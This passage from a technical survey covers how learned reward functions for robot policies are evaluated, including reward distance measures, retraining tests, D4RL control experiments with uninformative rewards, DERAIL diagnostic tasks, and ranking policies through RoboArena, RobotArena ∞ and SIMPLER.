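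Later measures address other weaknesses of EPIC. It draws states independently, so it may score impossible moves, such as an arm jumping across the table. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on such moves, which are unlike their training data, and takes the environment's real transitions into account. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise how EPIC's theorem measures the loss and show that EPIC gives no guarantee under their own definition. Their measures do give one, which covers the worst case over all pairs of policies and not just the best policies, but they require knowing how the environment responds to actions.

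All these measures need a true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without one, researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in a large group of rewards that agree. This works only if the rewards don't share a mistake. For example, ten networks trained on the same front-of-face runs may all reward moving the spoon behind the head.

### The trained policy's return

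Most studies train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. This tests the reward on the states that optimisation reaches, but a low return doesn't show whether the reward or the training algorithm failed.

Tien and colleagues compared the learned returns of the new policy and a good one to tell whether the learned reward or the algorithm was at fault. On HalfCheetah with the largest set of labels, the new policy had a benchmark return of 1,236, against 3,447 for the good policy. The learned reward also scored the good policy higher (816 against 191), so the algorithm had failed to find behaviour that scored well under the learned reward. This robot's benchmark reward is easy to learn because it depends mostly on forward speed.

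The learned return can't replace the true one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using scores from a vision-language model as the reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the arm never completed the task, because the model often marked it as complete too early.

A high true return is also limited evidence, since it comes from a single environment. Gleave and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to the cup. A person prefers the cup on the shelf to the table, and on the table to the floor. A learned reward that ranks the shelf first but the floor above the table will still produce a perfect policy as long as the shelf is free. If something blocks the shelf, the robot will drop the cup on the floor instead of putting it on the table.

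### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In the retraining test, researchers freeze the finished reward, train a new policy on it from random weights and measure that policy's true return. Ibarz and colleagues used it briefly on Atari games in 2018, and McKinney and colleagues made it the subject of their study.

A policy trained alongside a reward learns from successive versions of that reward. It learns to stand up or start moving from earlier versions, and uses the final one only to improve behaviour that is already good. A new policy trained only on the final reward starts in states that this reward may no longer score correctly.

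Gleave and colleagues report exact returns for a test of this kind in their maze. Two of the rewards came from an algorithm that learns from demonstrations while training its own policy.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 |

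The last two rewards look as good as the benchmark when judged using the original policies. The preference-based reward passed the test and still worked after the experimenters moved the wall, so failure isn't inevitable on a simple task.

On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues collected 2,000 synthetic labels over 50 rounds and varied the original policy's total training from one to eight million steps. At each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. The new policies did worse when the original policy had trained longer. The labelled clips fit the explanation given earlier for this, since they were concentrated at high rewards after eight million steps but covered the whole range more evenly after one million.

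A second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the robot was supposed to stay in one room. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the labels hardly constrained the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave those states very high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many had returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error by more than half, so very high scores by accident are less likely.

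The number of networks made almost no difference to the original policies, so the usual test would have shown no benefit. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging and shorter training may not work on larger problems. They also concede that someone who needs only one working policy in one environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. The test matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for example with a new robot or a better training algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied it to their repaired proxies for this reason.

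### More successes and more wrong drawers

Checking even a new policy's success rate can miss a problem. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, the video-based reward model described earlier. The arm succeeded more often, but it also opened the upper drawer instead in more runs. The researchers then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row.

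| Reward during training | Change in success, simulation | Change in wrong-drawer failures, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong-drawer failures, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

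Robometer would have passed an accuracy test too. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so the average mostly reflected the easy cases, in which the robot achieved little. The published figures imply that Robometer ranked those cases correctly about 91% of the time.

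The effect follows from a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The training multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded 17% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time and failed in some other way the remaining 69%. If these outcomes have rewards of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and the exponential is e^(2 × reward), the new probabilities are 34%, 25% and 41%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common, even though it scores below success, because it scores much higher than the other failures.

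This also gives a check that requires no training. The experimenter records the starting policy, sorts its runs by outcome and looks for a kind of failure that the learned reward scores above the runs it could replace. Luo and colleagues used the check to predict which of three cube arrangements would cause problems in a stacking task. Training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but didn't raise it in the other two. The check doesn't need a true reward function, but someone has to recognise runs that stack the wrong cube as a separate category.

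Their fix is to redraw each recorded run with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then score the new images, so opening the upper drawer no longer looks like progress. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it corrects only errors caused by moving the wrong object.

### Breaking the misleading correlation

Tien and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked. Penalising the policy for straying from the labelled behaviour made the results worse, because the policy exploited errors in the network that measured how far it had strayed. In a preliminary test, the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds of collecting new labels on its latest version.

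More labels of the same kind can't be expected to help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) report theoretical work on language models in which reliance on misleading features persists even with unlimited data from the same source. They propose adding pairs labelled as ties, in which two equally good responses differ only in the misleading feature. For the spoon, one such pair is 10 centimetres in front and 10 centimetres behind. The faulty reward scores these positions −10 and +10, and training on the tie would pull the scores together. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest difference in score and need fewer than with random selection.

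Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for better questions to ask instead. They built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. When the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, so a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

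Chen and colleagues' method picks the recorded run whose place in a ranking would reveal most about the reward, then uses comparisons to insert it into a sorted list. Finding its place among 16 runs takes about four questions and gives a label for its pairing with each of the 16. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five seeds rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and its standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0, because fewer seeds learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is modest, and every method did badly in a task that required finding the right door. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and create many wrong labels, a risk they barely tested.

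People can also explain why they prefer a run, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such reasons to learn a reward. In one simulated task, an arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A standard learned reward predicted 98% of held-out labels, but only 54% after the experimenters swapped the colours. With camera images instead of exact measurements, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the network was mostly relying on colour. Swapping the colours makes the accuracy test harder and still requires only labels, but the experimenter has to guess which correlation to break.

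Their method represents each run and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", as a list of numbers. It splits the run's list φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason ψ and a remainder:

$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel}$$

Suppose a run is (2, 3), with size first and colour second, and the reason is (1, 0). The two parts are then (2, 0) and (0, 3). Training requires the first part to explain the preference and the second to contribute equally to both runs' rewards. In practice the numbers have no such labels, so the network has to learn which direction corresponds to size. It learned this partly from a second task in which the larger cube was always blue.

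With exact measurements, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%, compared with 60% for a network trained on both tasks without reasons. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels included a reason. In each case, a program supplied the true reason one run was better, whereas a person might give an incomplete reason or not know what had influenced their choice.

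## Testing the test environments: when a wrong reward still earns a good score

Training a policy on a learned reward tests that reward only if a worse reward would have led to a worse policy. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether 17 common datasets of recorded behaviour meet this condition. They judged that 12 do not, because policies trained on a reward with no information about the task did nearly as well as policies trained on the benchmark reward, and sometimes better.

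Shin and colleagues needed these datasets to test their own method, which requires no new trials. The teacher compares clips taken only from existing recordings, and the program then assigns the learned reward to every recorded step. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses only recordings, then trains the policy. The method is attractive for robots that could break something while learning by trial and error.

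### The control experiment

The datasets come from *D4RL* (Fu, 2020), a collection recorded from hand-designed controllers, people and trained policies. For the simulated walking robots, each dataset is named for its source: "random" for random actions, "medium" for a partly trained policy, "expert" for a well-trained one, "medium-expert" for a mixture, and "medium-replay" for everything the robot did while learning to reach the medium level.

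Shin and colleagues trained policies on each dataset with three rewards: the benchmark reward, zero at every step, and the dataset's average reward at every step. They also recorded the score of a robot that acts at random. The main results use an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and are averages over three seeds.

| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random actions | Loss |
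|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Highway merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

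The loss is the gap between the benchmark-reward score and the best of the other three scores, divided by the gap between the benchmark-reward score and the worst of those three. For the medium maze, that is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. Shin and colleagues kept datasets with a loss of about 20% or more. These were the first four in the table and one in which a robot arm works in a kitchen. On five of the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, the constant reward led to a higher score than the benchmark reward.

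The mazes passed the test because their recordings show a ball travelling to one random place after another. A policy that only copies these recordings doesn't take the ball to any particular goal, so it needs a reward to learn where to stop.

A dataset on which a wrong reward still earns a good score can hide real differences between methods. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing preference questions, on a scale where 100 is the score with the benchmark reward. All five scored between 94 and 103 on HalfCheetah medium, but they ranged from 44 to 86 on the medium maze. In the maze, one method's learned reward predicted more held-out labels than a reward learned from random questions (80% against 69%) but produced a worse policy (53 against 72).

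### A loss of zero can have two causes

On the HalfCheetah expert dataset, AWR's similar scores across rewards are weak evidence that expert recordings make the reward unnecessary, because AWR learned very little from these recordings with any reward. It scored only 468 with the benchmark reward, while another algorithm, BEAR, scored 11,329. BEAR's results are better evidence, because it still scored 11,269 with a constant reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

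Whether a dataset passes also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the best uninformative reward lowered AWR's score by only 5%. With a third algorithm, CQL, the score fell from 5,603 to 1,145. The control therefore has to use the same combination of data and algorithm as the later experiments.

For the other algorithms, Shin and colleagues instead divided the drop by the size of the benchmark-reward score, which can mislead when that score is near zero. On HalfCheetah random, one algorithm scored −0.6 with the benchmark reward and −1.5 with a constant one. The formula gives a loss of 134%, but a difference of about one point is trivial for a robot that can score thousands.

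### New tasks from old recordings

Shin and colleagues also built tasks that the recordings never show in full. In one, a ball has to reach a goal in the medium maze without entering a forbidden region, which rules out the direct route. After 25 actively chosen questions, the policy took the longer way round. In an open maze, the ball learned to circle anticlockwise, although the recordings contained only trips between random points and no complete circles.

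For a cart with a pole attached, the researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, each 200 steps long, and trained three behaviours from the same data. The number of steps spent balancing the pole rose from 23 in the recordings to 111. Spinning the pole clockwise rose from 71 to 128 steps, and anticlockwise from 72 to 190. A policy that only copied the recordings would presumably stay near the first number in each pair, so those numbers serve as a rough control. The two spinning tasks are mirror images, so the large difference between their final results suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

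Six volunteers then labelled 100 pairs each for the medium maze. With 15 questions chosen from their pooled labels, the policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the benchmark reward. Uninformative rewards had reached at most 34.5 in this maze, so the labels clearly improved the policy. How the questions were chosen made little difference, since 15 random ones gave a score of 122.5.

### Why a wrong reward can work

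AWR learns by copying recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. An action in state s has the weight

$$w = e^{(R - V(s))/\beta}$$

where R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the algorithm favours good actions. Suppose two recorded actions from the same state led to returns of 3 and 1. With an average of 2 and β = 1, their weights are 2.7 and 0.37, so the policy copies the first about seven times as strongly. If every reward is zero, both weights are 1 and the algorithm copies all the recordings equally, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Cloning an expert gives an expert policy.

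A constant reward has the same effect if all runs last equally long. If run lengths vary, a positive constant makes the algorithm favour longer runs, so the way runs end gives it information about the goal, as happened in the simulators that Christiano and colleagues had to change.

Policies trained on wrong rewards can outperform cloned policies, so copying doesn't fully explain their good scores. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. The wrong rewards were zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the benchmark reward multiplied by −1. On Hopper, policies trained on these rewards often outperformed both the cloned policy and the policy that made the recordings. A few outperformed policies trained on the benchmark reward.

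Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimistic algorithms and biased recordings. Many offline algorithms give a low value to any action that might lead outside the recorded situations, because the recordings contain no evidence about what happens there. The recordings are biased because runs that go wrong tend to end early. A policy that stays within the recorded situations for as long as possible will therefore avoid many failures, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

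Suppose the reversed reward gives Hopper −0.5 for every step of good hopping, and no reward can be lower than −1. Hopping for 1,000 steps then earns −500. In another recording, the robot falls after 50 steps with a total of −25, and the data end there. A fully pessimistic algorithm assigns −1 to each of the 950 missing steps, which brings the total to −975. Hopping therefore scores higher than falling, even though the reversed reward penalises it.

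This arithmetic holds only if the algorithm treats what follows a fall as unknown. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of failed Hopper and Walker runs when they trained on wrong rewards. That choice probably matters, because an algorithm that counted the fall as an ending worth 0 would score falling at −25 and not falling at −500, and so would learn to fall.

The effect weakened when the recordings offered many ways to stay within the data. With the medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the benchmark reward did. HalfCheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, so staying in the data longer doesn't separate good runs from bad ones, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. In Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, successful runs ended with a signal that the algorithms treated as lasting forever. There, the two most pessimistic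 algorithms often matched or beat cloning when trained with wrong rewards.

Li and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's helpful bias as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\ 0)}$$

where J* is the estimated best possible return and J_worst is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the wrong rewards give 95 (zero), 90 (random) and 20 (reversed), the bias is only 1.25. A dataset can thus have a low bias by this measure even though a zero reward costs just 5%. For testing reward learning, the loss that Shin and colleagues use is more relevant, since a failed attempt to learn a reward is much more likely to resemble random numbers than an exact reversal.

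Someone who only wants a working robot may welcome this robustness. Li and colleagues suggest choosing recordings deliberately so that an imperfect reward is enough. They also warn that the bias can work against the user, so that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

### What scores from 2026 show

Several papers from 2026 still use D4RL's walking data. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts from ten labelled pairs and uses a pretrained video network to label thousands more. Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE, their reward network with several experts, on six of these datasets. The table compares each full method with the simplest learned reward in the same study.

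| Study | Dataset | Simplest learned reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-based labelling | Hopper medium-replay | 36.5 | 91.1 |
| | Walker medium-expert | 103.4 | 108.1 |
| PrefMoE | Hopper medium-replay | 27.5 | 85.8 |
| | Walker medium-expert | 96.4 | 108.4 |

The Hopper gains are good evidence of a better reward, because a poor reward clearly led to a poor policy there. On Walker medium-expert, even the simplest reward scored close to the full method, so much of every score may come from the recordings. Averaging over both kinds of dataset therefore combines strong evidence with weak evidence. Neither study's main comparison includes a zero or random reward, which would show how much of each score a policy can earn without a useful reward.

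The same control would help with *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reports strong results on Meta-World from as few as ten questions. Li and colleagues used different Meta-World recordings, so their findings may not apply to those in *OPRIDE*. But when a method uses so few labels, it is especially useful to know what the policy would have learned without any.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* does include the control. For every offline task, it reports scores for a policy trained on the benchmark reward and a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere. If the two scores are far apart, a policy's return can help show how good its learned reward was. If they are close, the training algorithm is making little use of the reward, and returns on that dataset can't be used to tell good learned rewards from bad ones.

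Other researchers have changed the data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recorded new datasets because wrong rewards could still earn high scores on existing ones. For the same reason, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids D4RL and uses recordings of robots that explored without any task. On four Walker tasks, its method averaged 763, while five earlier methods averaged between 233 and 254.

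Such uniformly low scores could mean that the earlier methods learned poor preferences, or that their training algorithms cannot learn from this kind of recording at all. Training the same algorithms on the benchmark reward would distinguish the two explanations. If the scores stayed low, that would suggest the dataset is too hard to test reward learning, whereas other datasets can be too easy.

### Small tasks that isolate one failure

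When a method fails on a walking robot, the cause could be the labels, the reward network, exploration or a programming error. Freire and colleagues built DERAIL, which includes the two early-ending tasks described earlier, to separate these causes. Each task is as simple as possible and tests one ability, like a unit test in software. The team ran existing implementations of several algorithms, most of which learn from an expert's demonstrations and one of which is the 2017 preference method. They used 15 seeds per task and mostly default settings, so some failures might disappear with tuning.

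RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm can tell a good decision from a lucky one. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or try a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the expert as if it could choose the lucky outcome, did badly. A later version that accounts for chance did well.

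In NoisyObs, the agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and must reach the centre and stay there. It receives its two coordinates and 20 random numbers, so an algorithm that fits the noise will fail. One of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm did much worse than the other two. The preference method's results varied widely between seeds. On a larger grid, the method's average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suspect that some noise keeps the policy from settling too early, which gives the teacher more varied clips to compare.

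In InitShift, the learner starts from a different position than the expert. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and turns right twice, earning a reward of 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives −1. The demonstrations don't cover this choice, and algorithms that learned to value the expert's actions did worse than random because they kept turning right. Only the preference method succeeded, because its teacher compares runs that begin where the learner starts.

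The preference method had trouble with the early-ending tasks. The implementation compares clips of equal length, and every step has the same reward, so all clips tie and the labels contain no information. The network then keeps whatever reward it started with. Depending on the random seed, the agent performed like an expert or no better than chance.

Separate tasks also help show what a change to the method improves and what it makes worse. When Freire and colleagues gave the preference method a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, it did better on a task that requires exploration but worse on one where the agent must walk to a nearby goal on a large grid. They think the bonus made the agent explore too much. A single walking task would have combined both effects in one score.

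Cloning also did well on several DERAIL tasks, including NoisyObs and the large grid, so a good score on those tasks doesn't require a learned reward. The same was true of the expert recordings in D4RL. But cloning performed close to random when the agent had to follow a new curve each time or sort a list of numbers.

### Building a test for placing a cup

These results suggest how to design a new test. Suppose a simulated arm has 200 steps to move a cup of coffee from a table to a shelf. The designer first writes a benchmark reward in code, for example +1 for each step the cup stands upright on the shelf with the gripper open, and −1 for each millilitre spilled.

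Scoring a few imagined runs by hand before training can reveal a badly set reward. A careful arm that has the cup in place for the last 100 steps and spills nothing earns 100. A faster arm that has it in place for 140 steps but spills 50 millilitres earns 90. If the penalty were only 0.1 per millilitre, the faster arm would earn 135, and the benchmark would score it above the careful one despite the spill.

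Every run should continue for all 200 steps, even if the cup breaks, so that its length doesn't indicate what happened in it. Each reset draws a new cup position, fill level and shelf height. The designer saves 100 of these starting points and uses them to compute every method's final score. Some should lie outside the range in the labelled runs, as in InitShift.

The video has to show everything the reward depends on. Dark coffee on a white table makes a spill visible, and a second camera shows whether the cup is resting on the shelf or still hanging from the gripper. The designer can test this by asking a few people to label 50 pairs of clips with very different returns. If their labels often disagree with the benchmark reward, either the video leaves out something relevant or the reward is wrong.

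The controls come next. The table gives invented average returns for two sets of recordings, one of skilled runs and one of assorted movements that only sometimes end at the shelf.

| Reward used in training | Skilled recordings | Assorted recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 96 | 90 |
| Constant | 94 | 22 |
| Zero | 93 | 20 |
| Random numbers | 92 | 21 |
| Benchmark × −1 | 88 | 4 |
| Learned from preferences | 95 | 80 |

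The learned reward scores higher on the skilled recordings, but a constant reward does almost as well there, so that score is almost no evidence that the learned reward is good. On the assorted recordings, it closes 58 of the 68 points (85%) between the best wrong reward and the benchmark. If the arm learns by trial and error instead, the controls should include constant rewards of both +1 and −1, because one may happen to encourage the right behaviour when the other doesn't.

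Every result needs several seeds, each with new labels, a new reward network and a new policy. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 points across seeds, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 16 points with three seeds per method and 9 with ten, so a 10-point lead would be unconvincing in either case.

Finally, the designer adds a version in which a shortcut stops working. In the labelled runs, the shelf might always be the highest surface in the room, so a network could predict most labels from the height of the cup alone. The new version lowers the shelf and puts a tall cabinet beside it. An arm trained to maximise the cup's height will put the coffee on the cabinet or hold it in the air. The designer should also train a policy on the benchmark reward in this version, because if that policy fails too, the new layout may be too difficult.

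## Ranking robots without a reward: paired comparisons and simulated copies of real scenes

Code can score every finished policy in a simulated test, but a real arm that tidies desks has no such score. A success rate from one laboratory is also a poor guide to how the arm will do with other desks, objects and lighting. One way to rank policies for such an arm is to have people watch two of them attempt the same task and pick the better one, then combine many of these judgments. Another is to test the policies in a simulated copy of a real scene, which helps only if they rank in the same order there as in reality.

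The comparisons here judge policies that have already finished training, instead of training a reward.

### RoboArena: two unnamed policies on one real task

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organised blind comparisons at seven universities that own the same equipment, a Franka arm with a camera on its wrist and at least one beside it. They tested seven policies, all neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and can work in rooms they have never seen. Each comparison goes as follows:

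1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from starting conditions that the evaluator matches as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, names the better policy and explains the choice in writing.

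Conditions have to match only within a pair, so laboratories don't have to reproduce each other's tables or lighting. This allows far more variety than a conventional test, such as the one Atreya and colleagues used for comparison, which has 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy.

### A ranking model that allows for different tasks

The Bradley-Terry model can turn these judgments into a ranking by giving each policy a single score, but it assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. In RoboArena, one pair of policies may face an easy task and the next a nearly impossible one, and a policy may be good at stacking but bad at wiping. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks:

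$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big]$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), θ is a policy's overall ability, τ_t is the difficulty of group t, ν_t is the share of comparisons in that group, and ψ is a policy's extra strength or weakness in that group. Each term is the chance that A succeeds and B fails.

Suppose policy A has an ability of 1, policy B has an ability of 0, and neither has a special strength. At a difficulty of 0.5, only A succeeds 39% of the time and only B succeeds 14% of the time. At a difficulty of 4, these figures fall to 4.7% and 1.7%. Hard tasks rarely separate the policies, but the ratio of A's wins to B's is the same at both difficulties, so only the special strengths ψ, and never difficulty alone, can change which policy should win more often.

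Nobody labels the groups, so the program estimates how likely each comparison is to belong to each group, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit, and repeats. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, it must estimate 420 special strengths from 612 comparisons, so a penalty keeps the special strengths small. The model treats every preference as if one attempt succeeded and the other failed, although evaluators often preferred one of two attempts that had made equal progress.

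### How well 612 comparisons ranked the policies

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task and scored their progress. The average progress scores from all 4,284 runs gave a reference ranking. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the conventional test's ranking did, and the model with task groups did better than plain Bradley-Terry. About 100 comparisons, or roughly five for each possible pair of policies, were enough for a good ranking.

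The reference somewhat favours RoboArena, because it comes from the same evaluators and tasks, and two sevenths of its runs are the same ones the evaluators compared. The result is good evidence that a few comparisons can replace exhaustive scoring, but weaker evidence that the evaluators' tasks are the ones users will want done.

An overall ranking can also hide large differences between tasks. Atreya and colleagues had a language model summarise each policy's results, with links to the videos. According to its summary, the strongest policy usually did well at moving objects and handling cloth, but lost or tied most comparisons involving tools. Someone who wants a robot to wipe tables might be better off with a lower-ranked policy.

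### RobotArena ∞: from a video to a simulated scene

RoboArena still needs a person beside a robot for every run. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, replace the real scene with a simulated one, so people only have to watch videos. Their program builds each scene from a recorded demonstration:

1. It works out where the camera stood by adjusting a rendered model of the robot until it lines up with the robot in the video.
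2. Gemini, a vision-language model, outlines the objects and guesses their mass and friction. Other networks turn the outlined images into 3D shapes and place them in the scene.
3. An image-editing network removes the robot and the objects from the first frame, which leaves a clean background.
4. The program tunes the simulated arm's controller until the arm follows the recorded movements.

Six policies then attempted the tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 8,749 comparisons of videos from 70 scenes, without knowing which policies they were watching. To qualify, they had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. They also had to describe both attempts before choosing. Jangir and colleagues report that requiring written explanations made the answers more accurate.

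They fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and leave out ties, which can make two policies look further apart than they are. If A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 10 and 60 are ties, the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, although viewers saw no difference most of the time. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks 15 RoboArena policies with Davidson's extension of the model, which treats a tie as a third possible result.

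The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Their formula treats all 8,749 comparisons as independent. But if each policy ran once per scene, there were only 1,050 different pairs of videos, and people judged each about eight times. More votes on the same videos reduce the uncertainty about what viewers think of them, but not about how the policies would perform in new scenes.

#### What supports the ranking

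Gemini also scored the progress of each run, and its ranking of the six policies matched the human ranking exactly, which a random ranking would do once in 720 times. This suggests that a model can replace the human viewers, but it doesn't show whether the simulated runs resemble real ones, because people and Gemini judged the same simulation.

Jangir and colleagues directly compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. They recreated the task and ran three policies in both settings. Two succeeded in both, and the third failed in both. The researchers argue that a full check would require exact physical copies of many scenes, which is the work their method is meant to avoid. The difficulty is real, but the ranking still has little evidence from real robots.

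All the policies that Jangir and colleagues tested on both sets of scenes scored much lower in the 70 automatically built scenes than in four scenes that researchers had built by hand from the same source of recordings. The team concludes that the four scenes overestimate performance because they are too few and unrepresentative. The automatic scenes might also be less faithful copies, which would lower the scores. Finding out which explanation is right would require running the policies on real robots.

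### SIMPLER and its two measures

The four hand-built scenes come from SIMPLER. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER and a way to validate such copies. SIMPLER places simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background, matches the colours of the objects and the robot to the real ones, and tunes the arm's controller. The aim is to rank policies correctly, even if the simulated success rates differ from the real ones.

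The first measure is the Pearson correlation r between real and simulated success rates, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. It can change a lot because of chance if all the policies are about equally good. The second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts ranking errors by how much they matter:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

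R is the real success rate, and the last factor is 1 if simulation puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to the published results for picking up a Coke can. RT-1, RT-2-X, RT-1-X and Octo-Base are policies trained on recordings of real robots.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a misordered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
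| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 6.7 points |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 5.4 points |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 6.7 points |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | 0 |

The average of the last column is 3.1 points, so the MMRV is 0.031, and r is 0.976. Both values are excellent, yet the simulator reverses the order of the three best policies. Choosing the policy that ranks first in simulation would give a real success rate only 6.7 points below the best. The real success rates are consistent with 75 trials per policy, and if that is the number, even this gap could be due to chance. Swapping RT-1-X with Octo-Base would have added about 0.16 to the MMRV, because their real success rates are 47 points apart.

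Over three tasks with this robot, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. A less demanding method, which measures how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, did worse on both, with averages of 0.308 and 0.375.

Li and colleagues also used the simulator to predict how the colour of the robot's arm would affect each policy. In simulation, Octo-Base's success rate varied between 0% and 29% with arm colour, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0% and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. The two drops are similar in percentage points, but only Octo-Base failed completely.

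### Closer copies and newer policies

SIMPLER's flat backgrounds don't work for cameras that move with the robot's wrist, which most newer policies use. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scans the whole room instead. A person films the room for two to five minutes, and a program represents it as many small coloured discs that it can draw from any angle. A physics simulator handles the movements and collisions. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

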